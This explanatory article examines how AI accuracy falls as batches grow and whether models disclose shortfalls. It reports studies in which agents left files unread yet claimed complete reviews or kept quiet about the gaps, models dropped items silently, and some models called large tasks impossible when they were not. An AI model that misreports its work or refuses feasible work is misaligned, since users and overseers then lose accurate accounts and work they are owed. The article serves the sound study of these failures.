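# Should AI systems announce when a request exceeds their reliable batch capacity?

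## What does it mean for a request to exceed a model's reliable batch capacity?

A batch is the set of items a user submits in one request, such as customer comments to classify, files to check or documents to summarise. A model's reliable batch capacity is the largest number of items at which it still meets a stated accuracy standard on a given task. A request with more items exceeds that capacity, though the model will usually produce an answer anyway.

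*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) starts with a user without technical training who pastes film reviews into a prompt and asks how many are positive. Suppose there are 500 reviews, and the model can classify any one of them correctly on its own. It now has to judge all 500 and add up the results, and it replies that 312 are positive. If the true number is 297, the reply contains no sign of the error, and the user could find it only by reading the reviews, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

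### Hard limits and the soft limit

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can draw on at once, including those of its own answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory. A separate limit caps the length of the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of the company's strongest models, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the output. Developers can also set a lower output cap for a single request, for instance to save money, according to OpenAI's help pages.

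Software can detect these hard limits by counting tokens. According to Anthropic, its newer models return an error when the prompt and answer together exceed the window, whereas older ones silently cut the text. An answer that breaks off partway carries a machine-readable label. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "max_tokens" for an answer that reached its length cap and "model_context_window_exceeded" for one that filled the window. It advises developers to append a notice that the output is incomplete. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a page of its programming reference, describes a similar field that gives the reason a response is incomplete.

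Users can exceed even a hard limit without noticing. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest text as new text comes in. A request to OpenAI fails with an error by default if the input is too long, but under an optional setting called "auto" the system removes material from the beginning of the conversation and processes the rest. If that material included the first sixty reviews, the count will leave them out.

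The film reviews are far below these limits. At 136 tokens each, roughly the average item length in a set of experiments by Chen and colleagues, 500 reviews come to 68,000 tokens, or about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's maximum input. More than 6,000 would fit. The user is likely to reach a soft limit first, where answers still arrive in full sentences and in the requested format but are less accurate. Reaching this limit doesn't trigger an error. The usual label on a finished answer, "end_turn" in Anthropic's system, means only that the model ended the answer without being cut off. An answer can have this label even if it covers only 220 of the 500 reviews or misclassifies forty of them.

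There is good evidence that the soft limit lies well inside the context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models, kept the question and the relevant sentence fixed while adding surrounding text, and performance became less reliable as the input grew. That experiment tested length, but a larger batch also requires more separate judgements. When Chen and colleagues more than doubled the length of each item by adding irrelevant sentences, success at a given number of items stayed about the same. This is a reason to state capacity in items rather than tokens, at least for work of this kind.

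### Why capacity depends on the standard

Whether a model is reliable on a batch depends on how many errors are acceptable. If a model classifies each review correctly with probability *p*, regardless of batch size, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a batch of *n* reviews entirely right is *p*^*n*. The expected number of errors is *n*(1 − *p*).

| Items | Chance that all are right, at 99% per item | Expected errors, at 99% | Chance that all are right, at 99.9% per item | Expected errors, at 99.9% |
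|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1 | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5 | 60.6% | 0.5 |

A model that gets each item right 99% of the time is very unlikely to complete a batch of 500 without a mistake, but it will make only about five errors. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the user needs. For someone who wants a rough idea of how audiences liked a film, five errors change the share of positive reviews by at most one percentage point. For a lawyer checking 500 contracts for a dangerous clause, one miss may be too many.

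A model's capacity is the largest batch it can complete faultlessly with at least a required probability *s*. Solving *p*^*n* = *s* gives *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), which is rounded down to a whole number of items. With *s* at 90% and *p* at 99%, *n* is 10.48, so the capacity is 10 items. Raising *p* to 99.9% increases it to 105. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for long chains of steps but rounds up, because it looks for the first length at which the model falls below the required probability.

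Small gains in accuracy per item greatly increase capacity. Large batches still require very high accuracy. For a 90% chance of getting all 500 reviews right, a model needs about 99.98% accuracy per item, or one error in roughly 4,700. A user who accepts a 50% chance of an error-free batch could give the 99% model 68 items, instead of the 10 allowed by a 90% chance.

Other standards give different answers, so a published capacity figure is of little use unless it states its standard. If the user asks only that 98% of items be right on average, a model with a constant 99% accuracy meets that at any batch size, and its only capacity limit is the context window. If the user needs only the exact total, which is how Chen and colleagues score their main test, errors can cancel. For example, one positive review counted as negative and one negative review counted as positive leave the total correct.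 For 100 reviews at 99% accuracy, with mistakes equally likely in either direction, the chance of a correct total is about 46%, while the chance that every label is correct is 36.6%.

### Accumulated errors and a true capacity effect

The figures in the table assume a constant error rate, so a careful human clerk who errs once in a hundred reviews would produce the same ones. Splitting the 500 reviews into fifty requests of ten would not change them, since the same 500 chances of error remain. A true capacity effect, by contrast, is a fall in accuracy per item caused by having more items in the request. If a model is 99% accurate per review in a batch of ten but only 95% accurate in a batch of 500, the expected number of errors in the large batch is 25 instead of five. Smaller requests could prevent some of those 20 extra errors.

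To separate accumulated single-item errors from a loss of accuracy caused by batching, one can measure accuracy on single items, calculate what accumulation alone would predict for a full batch, and compare that with the actual results. Chen and colleagues did something close to this. They gave every item to every model alone and built their batches only from items that all the models got right. Accumulated single-item errors should then cause very few failures, yet success fell steeply as batches grew. Part of that fall comes from mistakes in adding up, since a model can label every review correctly and still report the wrong total, but the models also mislabeled individual items.

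To look for a mechanism, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models managed the first step almost perfectly. The researchers judged each later step by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later steps count as wrong. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and found that models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, an effect they named self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect, but Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not.

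Since most leading models now reason in this way, self-conditioning is probably a smaller part of the problem than it was in 2025. It cannot be the whole problem, because reasoning models also did worse on large batches in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If errors cluster, with many in a few batches and none in the rest, the chance of a faultless batch is higher than *p*^*n*, but the bad batches are worse. The formula is best used as a baseline.

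### What the user may receive

A request to classify 500 reviews can end in several ways:

- The model classifies all 500 and meets the standard.
- Before starting, it warns that 500 reviews are too many to classify reliably in one request, and perhaps proposes smaller batches.
- It classifies the first 200, gives the result for those, and states that 300 remain.
- It leaves out seventy reviews and presents the total as if it covered all 500.
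- It gives an answer for every review, and some of the answers are wrong without any sign of which or how many.

A flag is any statement, before, during or after the work, that the result is or may be incomplete or unreliable. The second and third outcomes both contain one. In a flagged refusal, the model declines all or part of the batch and gives its reason. The last two outcomes are silent partial failures, in which some items are missing or wrong and the model gives no flag. A flag on a batch that the model would have handled well is a false alarm, which wastes the user's time.

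Chen and colleagues also count answers too garbled for a program to read, but users can at least see those failures. How easily they can spot a silent failure depends partly on what they requested. If they asked for a numbered list of 500 labels, they can easily find a gap at number 431 with a spreadsheet, but they can't see that gap if they asked only for a total. Neither format shows whether a label is wrong.

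### Unable to do the work, or stopped before doing it

A model can omit items even when the batch is not too large. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave only five of the eight parts a request required, without indicating that it had stopped early. Eight parts are not many, and the experiments showed that models could write longer answers when pressed to, so the model did less than it could have.

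The same thing happens with agents, which are models that work in steps with tools, for example by opening files or running code. An agent may give part of its work to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back to it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files that fitted within each model's context window. They counted a file as touched if the agent or a subagent had received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file untouched in most runs. The files' fitting in the window does not prove that a model could have reviewed them all well, but it could surely have read one line of each, so inability is a poor explanation for the untouched files.

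An agent leaves a record of its actions, so its final report can be compared with what it did. Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete runs into admission, where the agent disclosed the gap; omission, where it did not mention the gap; and explicit overclaim, where it claimed a complete review. An overclaim is a report of work that the record shows the agent did not do, so identifying one does not require guessing the agent's intent. An agent that searches selectively and says so has not overclaimed.

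A truthful report depends on which of the two causes applies. A model that cannot classify 500 reviews reliably should say that its accuracy is doubtful at that size. A model that read 220 and stopped should say so, and perhaps offer to continue. If it falsely claimed that the task was beyond its ability, the user might look for a stronger model when a second request would have been enough.

One suspected cause of early stopping is reinforcement learning, in which a person, a program or another model grades a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* conjectures, but does not test, that if graders often marked down long-winded answers, the model may have learned that shorter is better in general. If graders also reward answers that look complete without checking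 that they are, an invented label for review 431 scores better than a blank.

### Confidence and abstention

To flag the right batches, a model needs to estimate its chance of success, and both the calibration and the discrimination of its estimates matter. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, about 70% of the batches to which it gives a 70% chance of meeting the standard should meet it. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

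A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of batches and reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which batches need a warning. Another model reports 95% confidence before every success and 90% before every failure. Its calibration is poor because its confidence is far too high on the failures, but its discrimination is perfect, and a developer who knew the pattern could show a warning whenever confidence fell below 92%.

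Abstention means withholding an answer because the chance of error is too high. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, also applies the word to refusals on grounds of harm, and treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial answers. Partial abstention suits batches well because a model given 500 reviews can classify the 440 it is sure of and mark the other 60 as undecided.

Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Chroma's tests included misleading sentences close to the right answer. When uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to state that they could find no answer, while GPT models of the same period more often gave confident wrong answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used number puzzles of adjustable difficulty and found that models kept attempting puzzles beyond their ability instead of declining.

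## How does accuracy change as a request holds more items?

People first put several items into one request to save money. An application usually sends the same long instructions with every query. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) explains that a request holding *b* queries carries those instructions only once, which cuts the instructions' cost per query to 1/*b*. Reviewing research from 2023 and 2024 on this technique, known as batch prompting, Chen and colleagues note that accuracy consistently began to fall after a small number of items, and that the researchers did not test much larger batches.

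Newer models show the same pattern at small sizes. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* tested three Qwen3 models with 1 to 64 queries per request. Accuracy held roughly steady below 16 queries when the models sorted news stories by topic and below 8 when they solved school mathematics problems, but dropped sharply with larger batches.

### Eight easy tasks, up to 2,000 items

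Chen and colleagues ran much more extensive experiments in March 2026, using eight tasks that are easy one item at a time. Models had to judge whether a film review is positive, whether a number is odd, whether "apple" means the company or the fruit, what language a paragraph is in, and whether a news article is about technology. They also had to count the people named in a sentence, count the word "women" in a tweet, and solve short sums. In each task the model combined its results into a total, and it succeeded only if that total was exactly right. The batches held 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 items, but batches of news articles stopped at 200 because the articles are long. The researchers drew five random samples at each size.

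The researchers used nine of the sixteen models to screen out items that were too hard to get right even one at a time. They did not use the four most expensive models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these probably do no worse on single items than the cheaper ones. The researchers also dropped three other tasks, such as telling whether a sentence is in the active or passive voice, because the models were too unreliable on them even with single items.

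All sixteen models got worse as batches grew. The decline was slight up to about 100 items and clear above 200. At 1,000 items no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 success rates fell below 20%. Averages over all tasks and batch sizes differ widely between models:

| Model | Correct totals | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 2.6% |
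| Grok 4 | 70.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 69.4% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 37.9% | 1.3% |

These averages combine very small and very large batches, but they still allow some inferences about how accuracy declines. GPT-5 cannot have exceeded 40% at the two largest sizes, so to average 81.8% it must have got more than 90% of the batches of up to 500 items right. Its accuracy therefore stays high over a wide range of sizes and then drops. Qwen3-Instruct must have failed at least a quarter of the batches of 50 or fewer items, even if it failed every larger batch.

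Reasoning before answering seems to improve accuracy a great deal. Qwen3-Thinking, which reasons first, scored over 30 points higher than Qwen3-Instruct, a model of the same size. DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 by a similar margin. Price is a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-5 Nano cost about $0.13 per task and did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $4.68.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers asked twelve of the cheaper models to list a label for every item before giving the total. Wrong answers occurred in batches as small as two. Sometimes the total was wrong even though every label was right. Above 100 items, between a quarter and nearly half of the failures combined wrong labels with a wrong total. Answers that a program could not parse became much more common above 200 items and reached almost 30% at 2,000. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model left items out of its list, nearly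 always in batches of 500 or more, and it seldom warned the user.

Formatting can also fail in much smaller batches. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested how well models label political texts. With ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B, one of Google's open-weight models, gave unusable responses for 72% of the items in one task. In a separate test of OpenAI models, gpt-5.5 gave unusable responses for 68% of the items in another task. Typical faults were broken formatting and labels outside the allowed set.

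### Number of items or amount of text

A batch of 500 reviews contains more text than a batch of 50, so the fall in accuracy could be an effect of length. The padding test by Chen and colleagues is evidence against this. Adding irrelevant sentences at the beginning, middle or end of an item raised the average length from about 136 tokens to 326 but had little effect on success. At these averages, 500 padded items contain 163,000 tokens, more than the 136,000 in 1,000 ordinary items. If length were the main cause, results for the 500 padded items should have been at least as bad as for the 1,000 ordinary ones.

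The researchers then added batches made up of the longest and the shortest items in each dataset, and calculated Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with the length of the prompt. The correlation with length partly reflects the number of items, since longer prompts usually hold more of them. Among batches with the same number of items, the correlation between length and success was close to zero at every size from 2 to 1,000.

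This is good evidence for short, simple items but weaker evidence for others. The padding was labeled as irrelevant, so a model could skip it, whereas a longer contract has more clauses to read. The researchers also didn't test extremely long inputs, where they say length might matter more. Chroma's results on added text are compatible with this. For film reviews, item count predicts accuracy better than length does, but for long documents a user should probably worry about both.

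### How much of the fall is accumulated error?

The collapse looks dramatic partly because the scoring requires an exact total, which one wrong label usually spoils. Suppose a model mislabels two reviews in a thousand at every batch size, with mistakes independent and equally likely in either direction. It would report the right total for 91% of batches of 50, 70% of batches of 200, 47% of batches of 500, 31% of batches of 1,000 and 21% of batches of 2,000. This resembles the decline that Chen and colleagues found, even though the imaginary model's accuracy per item never changes. Success rates on exact totals therefore can't establish a true capacity effect by themselves.

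The lists of individual labels are more informative. When Grok 4 Fast mislabelled anything in a batch, it mislabelled 117 items on average. Even if all those batches had held 2,000 items, that would be an error rate of nearly 6%, and Grok 4 Fast had labelled every one of these items correctly when given them one at a time. The imaginary model would make about four mistakes in a batch of 2,000. Grok 4 Fast's errors were also clustered, since 78% of its runs contained none. Llama 3.3 averaged 54 wrong labels per affected run. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only five or six, which is much closer to what slow accumulation would produce. So both causes contribute, in proportions that depend on the model.

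The researchers acknowledged that asking for exact totals might exaggerate the problem, and left open whether models would do better on a more forgiving question. Seven months later, they tested one in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026). They gave fifteen mostly newer models 2,000 items with two possible labels and asked only which label was more common. The split was 55% to 45%, a margin of 200 items. A model that labelled each item with 90% accuracy and made independent mistakes would choose the wrong label about once in a billion tries.

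The models did far worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the fifteen, was right in 81.7% of its usable answers. Llama 4 Scout was right in 55.3%, and guessing would give 50%. Independent mistakes cannot explain these failures. Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the items. For every model, it differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements of the same items, and for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick by about 90. Models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle.

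In the March experiments, reshuffling the items had made little difference. The two results are consistent, because reshuffling a random list produces another random list, with both labels spread throughout. Six of the seven arrangements in the later study placed the labels in a deliberate pattern, so the average scores may be lower than a user with a well-mixed list would see. But real lists often have an order. If someone sorts reviews by date and a film's reputation improved over the year, the early reviews may outweigh the later ones in the model's answer. The effect was already visible with 100 items.

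### Reading, labelling and counting

The written reasoning that some models make available suggests that they often don't go through the whole batch. Chen and colleagues read all 222 reasoning records that led to a wrong majority label in four models. In 72% of them, the model mostly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200, although the prompt told it to evaluate every item. They then used a program to check which item numbers appeared in the records for both right and wrong answers. The records mentioned nearly all items in batches of 100 and 200, but less than 20% of items in batches of 2,000.

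In 30 runs with 2,000 items, the model's written record mentioned every item number, and 29 of those runs gave the right answer. Runs that mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items were much more common, and their accuracy ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the model. Complete runs may have differed from the others in more ways than coverage, and a written record isn't a full account of how a model reached its answer. Still, the pattern suggests many failures on large batches happen because the model samples the items instead of working through them all. In that case, a truthful model would report that it judged the first 200 items and extrapolated. Prompts that stressed processing every item, or suggested working in groups, did not reliably help the three models that received them.

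Another possibility is that models label the items well enough and then lose count. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark of questions about large collections of text. Half of the benchmark uses short texts that are easy to classify, with questions such as which label is most frequent or whether a label became more common after a certain date. The scoring gives partial credit. A count off by one earns 0.75, and a count off by ten earns about 0.06. Most models scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens. The researchers then wrote the correct label next to each text, which left little to do except find the relevant entries and count them. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points across four models, and the gain did not consistently grow on longer inputs.

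So these models mainly had difficulty finding and combining the information. The wrong labels in Chen and colleagues' lists are consistent with this, because writing out 1,000 labels is a different task from tallying them, and a model can be bad at both.

Some models that do try to work through everything are limited by how much they can write before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions in this half of *Oolong* at 256,000 tokens because its reasoning used up the maximum output length, even though the input filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro failed in the same way on 45%.

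OpenAI's models also fell short by leaving questions unanswered. At the same input length, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while the later GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Over all the questions, GPT-5 answered about 37% correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. GPT-5.2 often described the task as impossible or intractable. Bertsch and colleagues consider some caution appropriate here, but note that GPT-5.2 would probably have scored higher if it had attempted more. Anyone comparing models by accuracy on large batches therefore needs to know how many questions each one declined, since a low score can come from honest refusals as well as silent errors.

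Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, gave eleven models between 10 and 1,000 social media posts and asked 470 questions about them. Above 500 posts, errors in counts and percentages grew for every type of model. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only a little in the closed models and the largest open ones, but collapsed in the smaller ones. Some yes-or-no questions are easy however many posts there are, because a single angry post is enough to show that the collection contains anger. Models did much worse on comparisons, such as whether more than 30% of the posts are angry. The researchers told the models to answer without explanation and did not test the most powerful ones, so the results probably understate what models can do.

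### Harder items

The items discussed so far were easy. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, had earlier shown how much difficulty matters by joining several problems from existing tests into one prompt. They tested 34 models and arranged the prompts so that each problem appeared once in every position. Their score is the share of individual problems a model gets right, so a lower score means lower accuracy per item.

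DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.20% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when given one at a time, and an average of 96.16% when given 3 to 12 at once. On AIME24, a set of problems from a demanding mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 81.66% with one problem at a time to an average of 52.49% with 2 to 5. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 54% of the AIME24 problems when given one at a time, 35% in pairs, 17% in threes, 8% in fours and 6% in fives, but it lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K when given 12 problems at once.

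Accuracy on single items predicted accuracy on batches poorly. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models each solved 83.4% of the problems in MATH500, another mathematics test, when given one at a time. With nine problems in a prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 22% of them, while L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was trained to control the length of its reasoning, solved 67%.

Pan and colleagues think that many models spend too much reasoning on the first problem. The models they tested were most accurate on problems early in the prompt and did better when the easy problems came first. DeepSeek-R1 often left later questions unanswered, despite instructions to answer them one by one. Lack of space was not the main reason, since raising the maximum output from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference to the two models they tried it on. This also suggests that these two models' problem differs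 from that of the Gemini models in *Oolong*.

These models are from 2025, and current ones can surely handle more competition problems at once. The lasting result is that the same model had very different capacities for easy and hard items.

### Several instructions on one piece of work

Related research adds requirements to a single task. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks of this kind. In ManyIFEval, a model must write a text that follows up to ten instructions, for example on length, forbidden words or the use of capitals. In StyleMBPP, it must write a short computer program that follows up to six style rules. Unlike the items of a batch, the instructions all apply to the same output and may interfere with each other, though the researchers chose combinations that a model can satisfy together.

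All ten models followed the full set of instructions less often as the set grew. Compliance fell far more for some instructions than for others. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

The study also tested whether errors simply accumulate as instructions are added. If models followed each instruction as well in a group as alone, and failures were independent, multiplying the success rates for single instructions would give the chance of satisfying all of them. For ten instructions in ManyIFEval, this calculation was off by 34 percentage points on average. Harada and colleagues then multiplied the success rates that each instruction had when it appeared with nine others, and the error fell to 2 points. Independence was therefore a reasonable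 assumption here, and the first calculation failed because models follow each instruction less well when there are more of them.

Developers can't test every number and combination of instructions, so the researchers tried to predict performance from part of the data. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, with the number of instructions as its only input. Fitted to results for up to nine instructions, the curve predicted success at ten well, with an average error of 3 points. Its predictions for ten were much less reliable when it was fitted to results for fewer instructions. The average error was 9 points using results for up to seven and 15 points using results for up to five, with large differences between models.

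### Can capacity be one number per model?

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to produce such a number. He gave lists of rules to GPT-4o mini, each telling it to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so that every rule would add the same load and a program could check each replacement. From 642,430 replacements, he estimated that the model can handle about 37 or 38 rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. With the same model, type of rule and accuracy standard, the figure fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced.

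Models also differ in how their accuracy declines. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly. Other models declined at a steady rate, and others lost most of their accuracy early. Two models can therefore handle the same number of items at 95% accuracy but very different numbers at 80%.

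A single capacity figure for each model is not realistic, because capacity depends on how hard the items are, what the user asks about them, their order and how many errors are acceptable. A usable statement would be narrower, for example that a particular model, given up to 100 film reviews in random order, reports the exact number of positive ones at least 90% of the time. Such a figure also goes out of date. These experiments include models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-5.5, but not GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy may well collapse at a different batch size in newer models.

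A developer can measure how accuracy changes with batch size on one task using a few hundred test requests. Harada and colleagues needed about 500 requests for a stable estimate on ManyIFEval and 300 on StyleMBPP. The tests should include batches as large as those users will send. Good results at 50 items are weak evidence of good results at 500 items, particularly for a model that is nearly perfect until it reaches a threshold.

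## Do current AI systems say when they have fallen short?

Current AI systems usually don't say when they have fallen short, although models differ a good deal. There is little evidence on single prompts, but the evidence on agents is much better because researchers can compare an agent's final report with the record of what it did.

### Warnings in single prompts

In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, twelve models had to list a label for every item before giving a total. The researchers read the 171 runs with missing items to see whether the model had acknowledged a limit, for instance by suggesting smaller batches. The models did so in 27 runs (16%). GPT-5 Nano gave 19 of these warnings in its 28 runs with missing items. The other eleven models gave eight in 143 runs, all from DeepSeek V3, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

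These 171 runs are a small part of the failures. Nearly all the omissions were in the 1,260 runs, out of 4,620, that had 500 items or more, so at most one in seven of those large runs left items out. Many of the other large runs failed through wrong labels, wrong totals or unreadable output, and the researchers did not publish a count of warnings for those. A model that returned 1,000 labels and warned that its accuracy might be lower on such a long list would not be counted. Qwen3-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never left items out, so the count provides very little evidence about them. To save money, the researchers also excluded the four most expensive models from this experiment, including the three with the best results on totals.

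The required format may also have hidden some warnings. The prompt asked for a JSON object, a structured format that software can read, with one entry per item, then the totals, then a short field explaining the model's approach, which was the only place for a warning. If a model replied in ordinary prose that 2,000 reviews were too many, the researchers' software would treat the reply as invalid and try again, up to three times. A later attempt in the right format would replace the refusal. The researchers also capped answers at 20,000 tokens, or ten per item in the largest batches, and an answer that hit the cap would lose its final field along with any warning in it.

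The true rate of warnings could therefore be higher than 16%, particularly in ordinary chat, where no fixed format prevents a model from adding a warning. In *Oolong*, GPT-5.2 often described large counting tasks as impossible. But plenty of real software requires a fixed format, and in that setting most of the cheaper models rarely warned even when they had visibly dropped items.

### File reviews that agents could have finished

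Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with their transcripts in OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. They planted defects in each collection, such as a nightly backup that reports success while failing.

| Task | Files to review | Total input tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
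| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |
| Checking mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything and asked each one to report how it had scoped its review. Ordinary users may not ask for that, so these agents had an unusually good opportunity to disclose any gaps.

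A program used the transcripts to identify the files each agent had touched, leniently counting any file from which the agent had received at least one line. A separate model then compared the final report with the list of untouched files and labelled each incomplete run as an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. So 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading.

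| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Of those: admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
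| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The misleading share ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but two thirds of its incomplete reports did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything.

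A user's chance of getting a misleading report also depends on how often the model finishes. GPT-5.6-sol touched every file in 41% of runs and Opus 5 in 39%, but 56% of all GPT-5.6-sol's reports were misleading, compared with 36% of Opus 5's. Claude Fable 5 misled more often than Opus 5 when it fell short, but it fell short less often, so its overall rate of 40% was close to Opus 5's.

In one extreme case from the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports used misleading wording. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them.

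Claude Opus 5 gave a much better report in another run of the proof task. It wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and described the quicker checks it had made on the others. It called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It had opened all 74, according to the transcript. Opus 5 found two of the three defects, and a reader of its report would know which proofs still needed checking.

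### What the false claims concealed

Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the planted defects. Among agents that did not, those that claimed a complete review missed 58%, those that did not mention the gap missed 42%, and those that admitted it missed 77%. The last rate is the highest partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to spot. Admitting the gap at least gave users a reason to keep looking. Over all runs, agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 2% of the rest, so unread material explains most of what they missed.

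Of the runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. In another run that touched every file, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of their lines, and this did not count as an overclaim. A record of reading also does not show that an agent checked what it read. When the researchers gave a model one faulty proof and asked for a sign-off, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification beside it. Inaccurate reports are therefore probably more common than the labelled overclaims.

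The amount of material does not explain the untouched files, although the researchers could not rule out some effect of context limits for the open-weight models. Among the proprietary models, the proof task takes up 76% of the smallest context window, and the other tasks take up 27% or less. In each of the five tasks, at least one run touched all the files and found all the defects. The security audit is tiny by current standards, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of its 100 files, claimed to have read the full source code, and missed all four defects.

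So these are cases of stopping early and misreporting it. A warning that the audit's 100 files exceeded the model's capacity would also have been false.

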